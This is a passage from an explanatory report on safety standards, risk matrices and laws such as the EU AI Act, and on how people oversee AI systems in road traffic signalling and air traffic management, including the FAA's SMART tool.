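Railway engineers use EN 50126, a European standard for reliability and safety. Its 1999 edition has a sample risk matrix with four severity levels, from insignificant to catastrophic, and six frequencies, from frequent to incredible. The 2017 edition allows three ways of justifying a risk: following an established code of practice, showing that the system is as safe as a comparable existing one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Comparing with an existing system is attractive for AI because it doesn't require an absolute failure rate, but it's convincing only if the existing system did the same job under the same conditions.

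IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, turns a target into a *safety integrity level*, or SIL. A SIL applies to a safety function, such as "never give two crossing routes a green light", not to a whole product. The standard sets one group of limits for functions that work continuously or often and another for functions needed at most once a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) |
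|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The right-hand column is a useful comparison for human overseers, although SILs don't apply to people. An overseer who catches 70% of an AI's errors misses three in ten, which is too many even for SIL 1.

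A system that meets its target may still be worth improving. The previous section's "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rule, which requires reducing a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, applies to the middle of three zones of risk. Risks above that zone are intolerable whatever the benefits, and risks below it are small enough to need no further action. Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the middle zone's upper limit for the public at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and its lower limit at about 1 in a million.

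Suppose a device that detects conflicting green lights costs 5,000 over its life, and cuts the chance of a fatal crash at a junction over that time from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. If preventing a death is worth 2 million, the device's benefit is about 1,980. It fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a cost of two and a half times the benefit is probably not *grossly* disproportionate, so ALARP would favour installing it. ALARP doesn't set the value of a life or a threshold for gross disproportion, so engineers could reasonably disagree about the device.

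ICAO recommends ALARP for risks that remain in the middle zone after mitigation, and warns that a mitigation can create new risks. Its example is the reinforced cockpit door, which airlines introduced after the attacks of September 2001. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Requiring human approval is also a mitigation that creates a new risk, the delay discussed in the previous section.

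### How ISO 26262 gives people credit

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, is unusually explicit about what people can do when something fails. Engineers give each hazardous situation three ratings:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive, or death).
- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E4 typically means more than 10% of operating time.
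- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether the driver or other people involved can avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of them can, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the digits of the three ratings gives the same result if none of them is zero. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For a lower sum, ordinary quality management is enough.

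For example, a fault that makes a car steer itself out of its lane at motorway speed is rated S3, E4 and C3. These add up to 10, so the steering has to meet ASIL D. If the engineers argue that at least 90% of drivers could hold the car in its lane, C3 becomes C2, the sum falls to 9, and ASIL C is enough. The designers may then build the same steering to a lower standard because they expect the driver to cope.

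The size of this credit makes sense if the driver can cope. For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 gives a target of fewer than one failure per 100 million hours at ASIL D and one per 10 million hours at ASIL C. If 10% of drivers fail to control the car, the ASIL C rate leads to one uncontrolled failure per 100 million hours, the same as at ASIL D with no help from the driver. But if only 70% of drivers can cope, the ASIL C system has three times as many uncontrolled failures as intended, and if nobody can, it has ten times as many. The rating is then too low, and the car is less safe than if the engineers had not counted on the driver.

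Guidance in the standard accepts 20 successes in 20 trials as suitable support for a C2 rating. By the statistical method behind the 3 billion hours in the previous section, that result shows with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of people can cope. Showing that at least 90% can cope takes 29 successes without a failure, and showing 99%, for C1, takes 299. The people in the trials also have to resemble real users, who may be tired or looking elsewhere. Given the effect of mental load that Mole and colleagues found, a controllability rating based on attentive volunteers is likely to be too generous.

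### Singapore's matrix

ISO 26262 treats what people can do as an input to the assessment, whereas Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* uses the assessment to decide how people should be involved. It places an AI system in a two-by-two matrix according to whether the probability and severity of harm are low or high, and the organisation chooses among three arrangements based on the result. With a human *in the loop*, the AI only recommends and a person decides. With a human *over the loop*, a person monitors the AI and can take control. With a human *out of the loop*, the AI acts and no one can override it.

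Under the framework, organisations should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. For safety-critical systems, the framework recommends that a person be able to take control or, where that isn't possible, that the system be able to shut down safely. Safe shutdown is possible at a junction but not in a sector full of aircraft.

The government published the current second edition in 2020 as voluntary guidance, and has since added companion frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and AI agents in 2026. It is a planning aid, unlike the legal risk categories in "What does the law require of AI in traffic control?".

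A matrix of this kind can easily become circular. If a team rates the probability of harm as low because a controller checks every heading, the matrix will indicate that the system needs less human involvement, but once the team removes the controller, the probability is no longer low. To avoid this, the team has to rate the probability of harm without the controller. Traffic control also tends to combine high severity with low probability, and the matrix is least useful there because one rating implies more oversight and the other implies less.

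### Two systems on one scale

The three ratings in ISO 26262 can serve as a common scale for comparing a junction controller with an AI that proposes aircraft headings, although the standard covers neither. The ratings below assume a busy junction and a busy airspace sector, and do not yet account for automatic safety nets.

| Step | Junction controller | AI that proposes headings |
|---|---|---|
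| Hazard | Two crossing streams get a green light | A proposed turn puts two aircraft on converging paths |
| Worst credible outcome | Side-on crash, one or a few deaths | Mid-air collision, hundreds of deaths |
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C3 | C2 if the controller catches at least 90% of bad turns, otherwise C3 |
| Integrity level | D | C or D |

The junction is rated C3 because nobody could reliably prevent a collision. An operator in the control centre would have to notice the fault and react before the cars met, possibly about two seconds after the lights changed. Some drivers would brake in time, but drivers with a green light have little reason to expect cars from the side.

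The heading tool's rating depends on the controller. She may have minutes to check a turn, and she can reject it before the pilot hears of it. But if she catches only 70% of bad turns, as in the previous section's illustration, the rating is C3 and the tool needs ASIL D. If she checks each turn against the AI's predicted paths, the rating could be C3 even for an excellent controller, because any prediction error would affect both the turn and her check. This resembles the shared fault in the FAA's rule.

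The next step is to set a target. Suppose each system may cause at most one fatal accident in a billion operating hours, and that one in 20 conflicting greens kills somebody. The junction controller may then show conflicting greens at most once in 50 million hours, which is in the range of SIL 3. For the AI, suppose that one in 1,000 bad turns that the air traffic controller misses ends in a collision, with the rest averted by the pilots, the safety nets or luck. If the air traffic controller catches 95% of bad turns, the AI may propose at most one every 50,000 hours. If she catches none, the limit is one every million hours.

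The junction controller gets the stricter limit, although its accidents kill fewer people, because its output goes straight to the lamps, while a bad heading still has to get past several other defences. But this result depends on treating both accidents as equally bad. If a mid-air collision is a hundred times worse and the air traffic AI's target is a hundred times stricter, the AI may propose a bad turn only once in 5 million hours with the good human controller, and once in 100 million hours with no help from her. Without her help, the AI has a stricter limit than the junction controller. S3 and "catastrophic" cover both accidents, so neither label would show this difference in severity.

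The last step is to choose protections. For the junction, the obvious choice is an independent device that detects conflicting greens and forces the signals into a safe state, because such a simple check can be fast and reliable. A human overseer adds almost nothing in those two seconds. Headings would need a separate conflict check on each proposed turn, safety nets that don't depend on the AI, and a controller with enough time and information to reject a turn. The team would also have to measure how many bad turns she catches, since the limit on the AI changes twentyfold between the two cases.

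### Can a matrix rank risks correctly?

In the best-known criticism of risk matrices, the 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a matrix might have two rows and two columns, with probability and severity each scored from 0 to 1 and counted as high above 0.5. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low. Another hazard has a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65, and because its severity is high, the matrix rates it medium. But if risk is probability times severity, the first hazard's risk is 0.14 and the second's is 0.065.

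Both hazards lie on the line where probability and severity add up to 0.75. Cox showed that if all the hazards lie on that line, every risk with a medium rating is smaller than every risk with a low rating, so the matrix is worse than choosing at random. This happens because combinations with equal risk lie on a curve, while the borders of the cells are straight, so a cell can contain very different risks. Errors are worst when severe outcomes are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are in traffic control.

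The FAA's bands can cause the same problem. An accident that kills one person and happens twice in a billion hours is "extremely remote". An accident that kills 300 people and happens 0.9 times in a billion hours is "extremely improbable", one band lower. The second causes 135 times as many expected deaths, but both are classed as catastrophic, so the matrix can't rate the second as worse if they have the same kind of cause.

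ICAO lists Cox's paper among its references and largely accepts the criticism. It acknowledges that a matrix may rate a smaller risk above a larger one, or give very different risks the same rating. It recommends finer matrices, precise definitions, measured data and assessment by teams instead of individuals. These measures reduce the errors but can't remove them, because smaller cells still have straight borders. Matrices are easier to defend as a first sorting of hazards, with proper calculation wherever the decision is close or the stakes are high. The FAA requires quantitative data for complex changes, such as new separation minimums.

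People can still choose convenient inputs for a calculation. ICAO reports that assessors often find users adjusting definitions or data until the result falls in the green zone, or considering only a harmless consequence.

The choice of outcome therefore matters. If teams always rate the worst credible outcome, they will rate nearly every hazard in air traffic control as a collision, and severity will no longer distinguish between hazards. If they always rate the most likely outcome, they will rate nearly every hazard as a late correction with no harm. The FAA's solution is to rate each credible effect separately and look for the highest risk, which may come from a milder effect that happens often. This is more work, but it seems clearly better than choosing one outcome in advance. For example, a bad heading that often reduces separation and very rarely causes a collision would get two ratings,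 and the two effects might need different protection.

Cascading effects are harder to assess. Suppose a traffic flow tool fails and sends too many aircraft into one sector. The overloaded controller there misses 30% of bad headings instead of 5%, so the risk from the heading tool has risen sixfold even though that tool hasn't changed. A team that assessed the two tools separately might have rated the flow tool's failure as minor. ICAO concedes that matrices don't handle combinations and sequences of risks well, especially when different organisations own the parts. The FAA tells teams to consider credible combinations of failures, and engineers can draw fault trees that trace an accident back through its possible causes. These methods catch only the combinations that somebody thinks of. The 2026 US ground stop shows how far one failure can spread (see "What happens when the control system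 itself fails?").

For AI, the most serious gap may be the failure rates. The rates in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 work best for random hardware failures, which engineers can estimate from records of similar parts. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards mostly control its faults by requiring strict methods for specification, coding and testing. A neural network fits these methods poorly because nobody writes down the rules it follows, and testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. It can also give a dangerous answer without any fault, because it learned the wrong pattern. ISO 26262 doesn't cover such failures, and the car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that cause harm while working as designed.

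Engineers can often avoid needing a failure rate for the AI by giving the demanding safety function to a conventional component and letting the AI operate within limits which that component enforces. ISO 26262 allows a version of this, in which two sufficiently independent components share an ASIL D requirement and one may carry almost none of it. The approach suits a road junction, where an interlock only needs a list of which green lights conflict. It is harder to apply to aircraft, because checking a heading for conflicts requires predicting where every nearby aircraft will be, and that prediction can also be wrong.

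## What does the law require of AI in traffic control?

A severity rating determines how reliable a system has to be, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise the system. Laws can, and one of the most detailed is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties, including human oversight, apply only to *high-risk* AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into that category. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, if the EU product laws in Annex I require an outside body to assess that product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, and whether a system falls under one of them depends on the purpose its provider intends for it.

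Traffic lights come under the second route. Annex III doesn't mention air traffic or railways, which have their own regulators and safety laws. The Act's oversight duties therefore apply directly to many traffic lights but only indirectly to an AI that helps keep airliners apart.

### When is a road system high-risk?

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components used in managing road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in supplying electricity, gas, water and heating. According to Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, these are included because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life.

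Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains. The second test doesn't depend on what the maker intended. In Mondaq's example, an AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component because a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire, even if the maker sells it as a way to save fuel.

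For infrastructure, the European Commission proposes a narrower test. A system would count only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure by performing one of six functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting necessary maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, or supervising another safety system. Systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise would not count. This is hard to reconcile with the gas appliance example. An AI that optimises traffic flow, and could cause a crash if it failed, seems to meet the second test in Article 3(14) without performing any of the six functions.

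The Commission adds the condition that a member state must have designated the organisation running the system as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on essential services. As McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out, the same AI falls outside the category when any other organisation uses it. The AI at two identical junctions in neighbouring cities could therefore have a different legal status, even though a crash would be equally bad at either.

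Even a listed system can escape through Article 6(3). Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator, gives the four exceptions. They cover a system that

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- only improves the result of a human activity that is already complete,
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews it, or
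- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for an exception. Providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies, but the Commission wants them to read the exceptions narrowly. A system that makes a specific recommendation about the case at hand does more than the preparatory work an exception allows, and adding a person to approve the output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. McCann FitzGerald expects the exceptions to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects it does more than any of them allow.

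So the exceptions don't help most advisory tools, but these tools are already excluded at an earlier step, because the Commission doesn't regard a system that only informs people as a safety component.

Severity has a more explicit role in Article 7(2), which lists what the Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III. The criteria include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people can avoid depending on the system, how autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it. The Commission must also consider whether the outcome is easy to reverse, and harm to health or safety never counts as easily reversible. These criteria resemble the severity and controllability ratings of ISO 26262, but the Commission uses them only when it amends the list. Providers don't use them to classify their own products, so an AI that could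 cause one side-on crash gets the same label as one that could cause a pile-up in a tunnel.

### Acting and informing

The Commission illustrates its test with examples, which also appear in its online guide *Critical Infrastructure*. The table shows nine of them.

| AI system | Effect of its output | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Changes the lights | Yes |
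| Translates between a control centre and drivers | Informs people | Yes |
| Recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Detects a danger | Yes |
| Analyses traffic to optimise flow | Informs people | No |
| Predicts road maintenance needs | Informs people | No |
| Detects grid anomalies to support decisions about critical functions | Informs operators | Yes |
| Detects grid anomalies for a human operator to check | Informs operators | No |
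| Warns a grid control centre of coming outages | Informs operators | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | Informs operators and the market | No |

In the two main road examples, an AI that changes the lights is high-risk, while analytics that don't directly trigger any change are not. Many real systems lie between the two. Suppose an AI recommends 20 more seconds of green for the main road, and an operator presses "accept". The AI hasn't triggered the change directly, so the reasoning about analytics suggests that it isn't high-risk. But if it were otherwise treated as high-risk, the exception for preparatory tasks wouldn't apply, because its recommendation is too specific.

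The translation tool's classification is harder to explain. The tool only passes information between people, but the Commission counts it as high-risk because staff need it to communicate safely. If a wrong translation is dangerous enough to justify that classification, a wrong picture of the traffic could be too.

The Commission also draws opposite conclusions from the same fact. It excludes flow analytics partly because traffic systems can function without them. Bridge management can also function without the AI that recognises heavy objects, but the Commission takes this as a sign that the AI is an additional safety component, "comparable to an emergency button". The bridge example fits recital 55 better, since the recital describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI that runs the traffic lights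 fits that description slightly awkwardly, although the Commission includes it.

The line is harder to draw in the electricity examples. The two entries on anomalies both describe an AI that finds unusual patterns in grid data and shows them to people, but only the first system is high-risk. On a charitable reading, the first system supports urgent decisions, such as shutting down part of the grid, while operators use the second to plan improvements. The second entry does mention future improvements. However, the Commission then says more generally that a system lacks a safety function if it detects anomalies during operation so that an operator can check them, which the first system also does.

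The Commission argues that the outage warning tool doesn't create an outage by wrongly predicting one. This is true of false alarms, but the tool can also miss a real outage. If operators have come to rely on the tool and it gives no warning, they may not switch loads in time. Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion, described earlier, counts both kinds of error for this kind of task. The Commission might answer that the tool is only one of several safeguards, which is a better argument if the others don't depend on the same data.

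The Commission accepts that a malfunction in the imbalance forecasting system could mislead people inside and outside the company, affect grid stability and interrupt supply. It still excludes the system because the link to harm is indirect. Nearly every advisory system would cause any harm indirectly, through someone's decision, so this reason could exclude almost all of them.

### The industry's objection

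Before the Act was final, TM2.0's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, a position paper from 2023, objected to classifying whole sectors as high-risk. TM2.0 is a traffic management industry group whose 42 members range from ministries and cities to service providers. It wanted regulators to assess each use by what it calls the *functional space*, the set of actions that the system's output can trigger, which people define in advance. For example, if a filter discards every speed limit outside the range from 20 to 50 km/h, the AI can't cause a sign to show 130, even if the model malfunctions.

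The paper applies this idea to traffic lights. TM2.0 rates an adaptive AI as having low safety criticality if the equipment can show only combinations of lights that don't conflict, and high if the AI could turn any combination green, including lights that conflict. The Commission's traffic light example doesn't make this distinction.

TM2.0's argument is strong for conflicting greens, because a simple independent device can rule them out. It's weaker where the danger lies in a combination or sequence of permitted outputs. TM2.0 gives the example of a series of signs showing 110, 30, 110 and 30 km/h. Each limit is within the permitted range, but drivers would brake and accelerate erratically, so the group rates adaptive speed limits as medium. Similarly, a traffic light plan with no conflicting greens could still leave a queue of vehicles standing across a railway crossing.

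The Commission leaves some room for the functional space argument. It would have assessors consider whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. A supplier could therefore argue that an interlock at each junction takes its AI out of the category, although the plain example of adjusting traffic lights would count against that argument.

TM2.0 also gives a lot of weight to human decisions. It assigns low criticality to an AI that analyses live traffic so that an operator can open or close a lane, because the operator makes the decision. But if the AI misses a stopped car and the operator opens the lane without looking at the camera, the car is in as much danger as if the AI had opened the lane itself. TM2.0 later sent an open letter to the EU's AI Office. According to ERTICO, the transport partnership that hosts the group, TM2.0 asked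 for practical guidance, consistent classification, and a proportionate reading of risk that separates advisory tools from autonomous systems.

The guidelines don't seem to be final yet. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National regulators will probably follow it anyway, so the contradictions in the examples are worth fixing.

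### Duties of providers and deployers

The Act divides the work of oversight between the *provider*, usually the developer, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that the overseer must be able to do. Article 26 adds a duty for the deployer. For an AI that sets signal timings, the six work out roughly as follows:

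- *Understand.* The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. If its detectors count cyclists badly in heavy rain, she needs to know.
- *Stay aware of automation bias.* The system must reach the deployer in a form that helps her remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The Act stresses this for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision.
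- *Interpret.* She must be able to read the output correctly. A display might show whether a longer green comes from a measured queue or a predicted one.
- *Disregard.* She must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to ignore, override or reverse its output.
- *Stop.* She must be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, for example by returning the junction to a fixed timing plan.
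- *Assign competent people.* The deployer must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties cover two of the three parts of strong oversight defined in the first section. Being able to understand the system and interpret its output gives the person information. The powers to disregard that output and stop the system, together with Article 26, give her authority. Neither article expressly guarantees her enough time. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in too little time, but a supplier could reply that oversight measures need only be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context. For fast-changing traffic lights, a regulator will probably have to accept oversight of the AI's limits instead of each change.

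The duties concern what overseers must be able to do, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Requiring them to remain aware of automation bias achieves little if awareness does little to reduce the bias (discussed in "How well do people catch the errors of automation?"). A stop button is much less useful in a sector full of aircraft than at a junction, because stopping the system doesn't put the aircraft in a safe state.

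Human oversight is one of several legal requirements. According to Bundesnetzagentur's summary, the provider must also manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, record events automatically, give instructions, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, suspend it and inform the provider and regulator if it appears dangerous, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

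Providers of AI for critical infrastructure check their own compliance, without an outside body. Deployers are also exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires for some other high-risk uses. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission was consulting on a template for that assessment in November 2026. Companies that breach the main duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, which is an important limit in traffic control because cities run many of the signals.

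### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026, shows that only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by then.

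The rules are looser for systems already in service. The Act applies to a high-risk system that is on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that installs an AI signal controller in November 2027 would therefore have more than two and a half years to comply, while a private road operator that installs the same controller then might never have to.

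It's also unclear how the rule applies to a system that learns. Legal 500 notes that design changes are assessed for each type and model, but retraining a system on new traffic could alter its behaviour considerably without anyone redesigning it. Regulators will need to decide when retraining counts as a significant change.

### How the Act treats aviation and rail

The Commission notes that AI outside Annex III can still be high-risk through the product laws in Annex I, and mentions civil aviation and rail. The consequences depend on which of Annex I's two sections lists the law. The Act's requirements generally apply directly to products such as lifts and toys, which are covered by the laws in section A. Section B contains transport laws, including the directive on railway interoperability, and Article 2(2) exempts products under these laws from almost all of the Act, including Articles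 14 and 26.

In their place, the Act amends the transport laws. Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the Commission makes detailed rules for AI safety components under certain parts of that regulation, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Article 14. Two of those parts deal with air traffic management and its equipment. The aviation entry in section B covers only drones and their equipment, so Article 108 is the relevant provision for an AI that proposes headings to a controller. Article 106 makes a similar change for railways.

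A duty to "take into account" is weaker than a duty to "apply", and it falls on the people who write the rules, not on the air traffic organisation. It doesn't cover the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers, because that duty is in Article 26, which is in Section 3. Aviation law partly fills this gap by requiring controllers to hold licences and undergo training, but a licence doesn't show that a controller can notice when an AI has gone wrong.

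EASA has begun to turn the Act's requirements into aviation rules. Its first proposal, *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, was published in November 2025 and open for comment until February 2026. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with guidance on how to meet them, and covers systems that learn from data at EASA's Level 1 (assistance) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming). Applicants would need to show that they had developed and tested the model properly, that its users could understand and work with it, and that they had considered its ethical effects. A planned second proposal would connect these specifications to the rules for particular fields, including air traffic management. Until that happens, the specifications alone don't bind air traffic organisations.

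EASA takes a broader approach to advisory tools than the Commission does for roads. Its proposal covers tools that help a person gather or analyse information, which it classes as Level 1. The requirements for each tool depend on its level and how critical its function is. A wrong traffic prediction can therefore matter to an aviation regulator even if the AI never changes anything itself.

In the meantime, an EU regulation from 2017 requires air traffic organisations to notify the regulator before they change their *functional system*, which includes equipment, procedures and staff, and to assess the safety of the change. If the regulator decides to review the change, the organisation can't put it into service without approval. The regulation applies when an organisation adds an AI tool to its control room, although it doesn't mention AI. Because staff are part of the functional system,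 an organisation that relies on controllers to catch the tool's mistakes has to justify that reliance. Railways have a comparable procedure, in which an independent body checks the risk assessment of a significant change.

### The United States, South Korea and Britain

The United States has no general federal law that requires human oversight of AI in traffic control. However, its rules for the government's own use of AI cover the FAA, the federal agency that runs air traffic control. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used in safety-critical functions of traffic control systems is high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor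 them, train the people who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and, where feasible, a fail-safe. Officials can waive these requirements or decide that a particular use isn't high-impact.

The memorandum applies even if a person makes the final decision. Whether it covers SMART, the FAA's tool for recommending routes, would depend mainly on whether SMART's recommendation is a principal basis for the traffic manager's decision. It could well be, since managers can check the recommendations only in outline. The memorandum doesn't apply to a city that runs its own traffic lights, because a city isn't a federal agency. The FAA's procedures for assessing changes, described in the previous section, apply to AI as they do to other equipment.

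South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's law but defines its scope differently. Its category of "high-impact" AI includes systems that could significantly affect life or safety in the operation of transport. It uses the definition of transport in the country's traffic safety law, which covers roads, railways, ships and aircraft, as well as traffic control facilities. The category also covers energy and drinking water. An operator of high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people manage and supervise the system, and keep records of these measures. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

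The text of South Korea's law therefore covers air traffic control more directly than the EU's does, but the coverage may be narrow in practice. Korean officials have reportedly treated AI as high-impact mainly where no person takes part in the final decision, with highly automated cars as the leading example. Under that interpretation, an AI that proposes headings would not count as high-impact as long as a controller pressed a button to approve them.

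Britain has no general AI law, but it kept the EU's 2017 regulation on air traffic organisations after leaving the EU. A British organisation must therefore still show its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, that a change to its equipment, procedures and staff is acceptably safe. This requirement applies whether or not the new software is AI, and even if it only gives advice. But the regulation has no specific requirements about training data or automation bias, so whether these are examined depends largely on the Authority knowing to ask about them.

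### Is it safe to exempt advice?

One reason for exempting advisory systems is that a bad recommendation does no harm until someone acts on it, and a competent operator will reject some of the bad ones. Regulating every dashboard as a safety device would also be expensive and might discourage cities from buying tools that make roads safer.

But the exemption makes sense only if the operator rejects enough bad advice. Suppose, for illustration, that an advisory tool recommends a dangerous signal plan once in every 1,000 recommendations and the operator catches 70% of them. Three dangerous plans in every 10,000 would then reach the road, compared with one for an automatic system that makes the same mistake once in 10,000 plans. The Commission's distinction would make the automatic system high-risk and probably leave out the advisory one, even though the advisory one lets through three times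 as many dangerous plans. A supplier whose tool falls outside the high-risk category has no duty under Articles 9 to 15 to measure how often it recommends dangerous plans or how often operators catch them.

The exemption is also circular, because it relies on a human check without requiring the conditions that would make the check work. If the tool isn't high-risk, the provider doesn't have to design it so that people can interpret its output and resist automation bias, and the deployer doesn't have to assign anyone competent to oversee it. This is stranger still because Article 14 singles out automation bias as a particular concern for systems that provide information or recommendations.

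The Commission could answer that other protections remain. Legal 500 points out that employers must already ensure that staff who use AI understand it adequately, whether or not the system is high-risk. Road authorities also have ordinary duties of care, and suppliers can be liable for defective products. But an operator with only a general understanding of AI won't know that their tool loses track of queues when a detector fails.

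A better test would be what could happen if the operator accepted every output without checking it. This would avoid the circularity in the same way as for Singapore's matrix, and it fits the Commission's principle that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification. A provider with good evidence that operators catch the errors could then qualify for lighter duties. The test would cover many more tools, including some that could at worst cause a traffic jam, so it would need a threshold for the severity of the harm. Article 7(2) already contains suitable criteria, which the Commission uses for decisions about Annex III. It could extend them to the classification of individual systems, though that would probably require amending the Act.

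## How do people stay in charge of air traffic?

Air traffic staff already get a lot of advice from software, but almost none of it takes effect until a person acts on it. *Controllers* keep aircraft apart. *Traffic managers* work further ahead, keeping the number of flights bound for each sector and airport within what its staff and runways can handle. In the United States, the FAA coordinates traffic management from its Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. If traffic managers underestimate a storm, controllers get more aircraft than planned and still have to separate all of them.

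Controllers have software that predicts flight paths and marks possible conflicts. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that these tools don't suggest how to resolve a conflict, and that no system in use anywhere automates the controller's decisions. The first claim may be too broad, since the SKYbrary article described decision aids that were starting to appear at workstations, but controllers still separate aircraft manually.

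A conflict alert also only warns controllers and can't turn an aircraft itself. The tower controllers at Washington, for example, had warnings on their screens before the collision of January 2025. The main exception is the collision-avoidance system on board, which gives orders directly to the pilots (see "When should a machine be allowed to overrule a person?").

### SMART and its chain of approval

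The FAA's SMART tool advises traffic managers. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft separated. SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. According to Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, it uses machine learning to make predictions and is not a generative model like those behind chatbots.

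According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART is part of a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services. That system estimates how much traffic is coming and how much the airspace can take. SMART uses that data to coordinate routes and departure times.

Suppose SMART predicts that 46 flights will enter a sector between five and six o'clock, when it can handle only 40, and recommends a more southerly route for six of them. The recommendation goes through the following steps, which Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes:

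1. FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send the recommendation to the Command Center.
2. The Command Center passes it to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
3. Local managers at those facilities decide whether to act on it.
4. Controllers separate the flights that arrive, whatever the managers decided.

A local manager might refuse the change because a radio frequency in the southern sector has been unreliable all afternoon. No change happens without approval, so SMART would probably be Level 1B on EASA's scale, where the AI helps a person choose. The managers have the authority to refuse, and they usually have time to think because the tool works far ahead of the traffic. It's less clear whether they have enough information, because they can check SMART's advice only in outline.

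Having several people review each recommendation helps less than it might seem. They all rely on the same forecast, so if one of them misses a mistake in it, the others probably will too. Each may also check less carefully because the others are checking. The local managers probably add the most, since they are the most likely to know something that isn't in the data.

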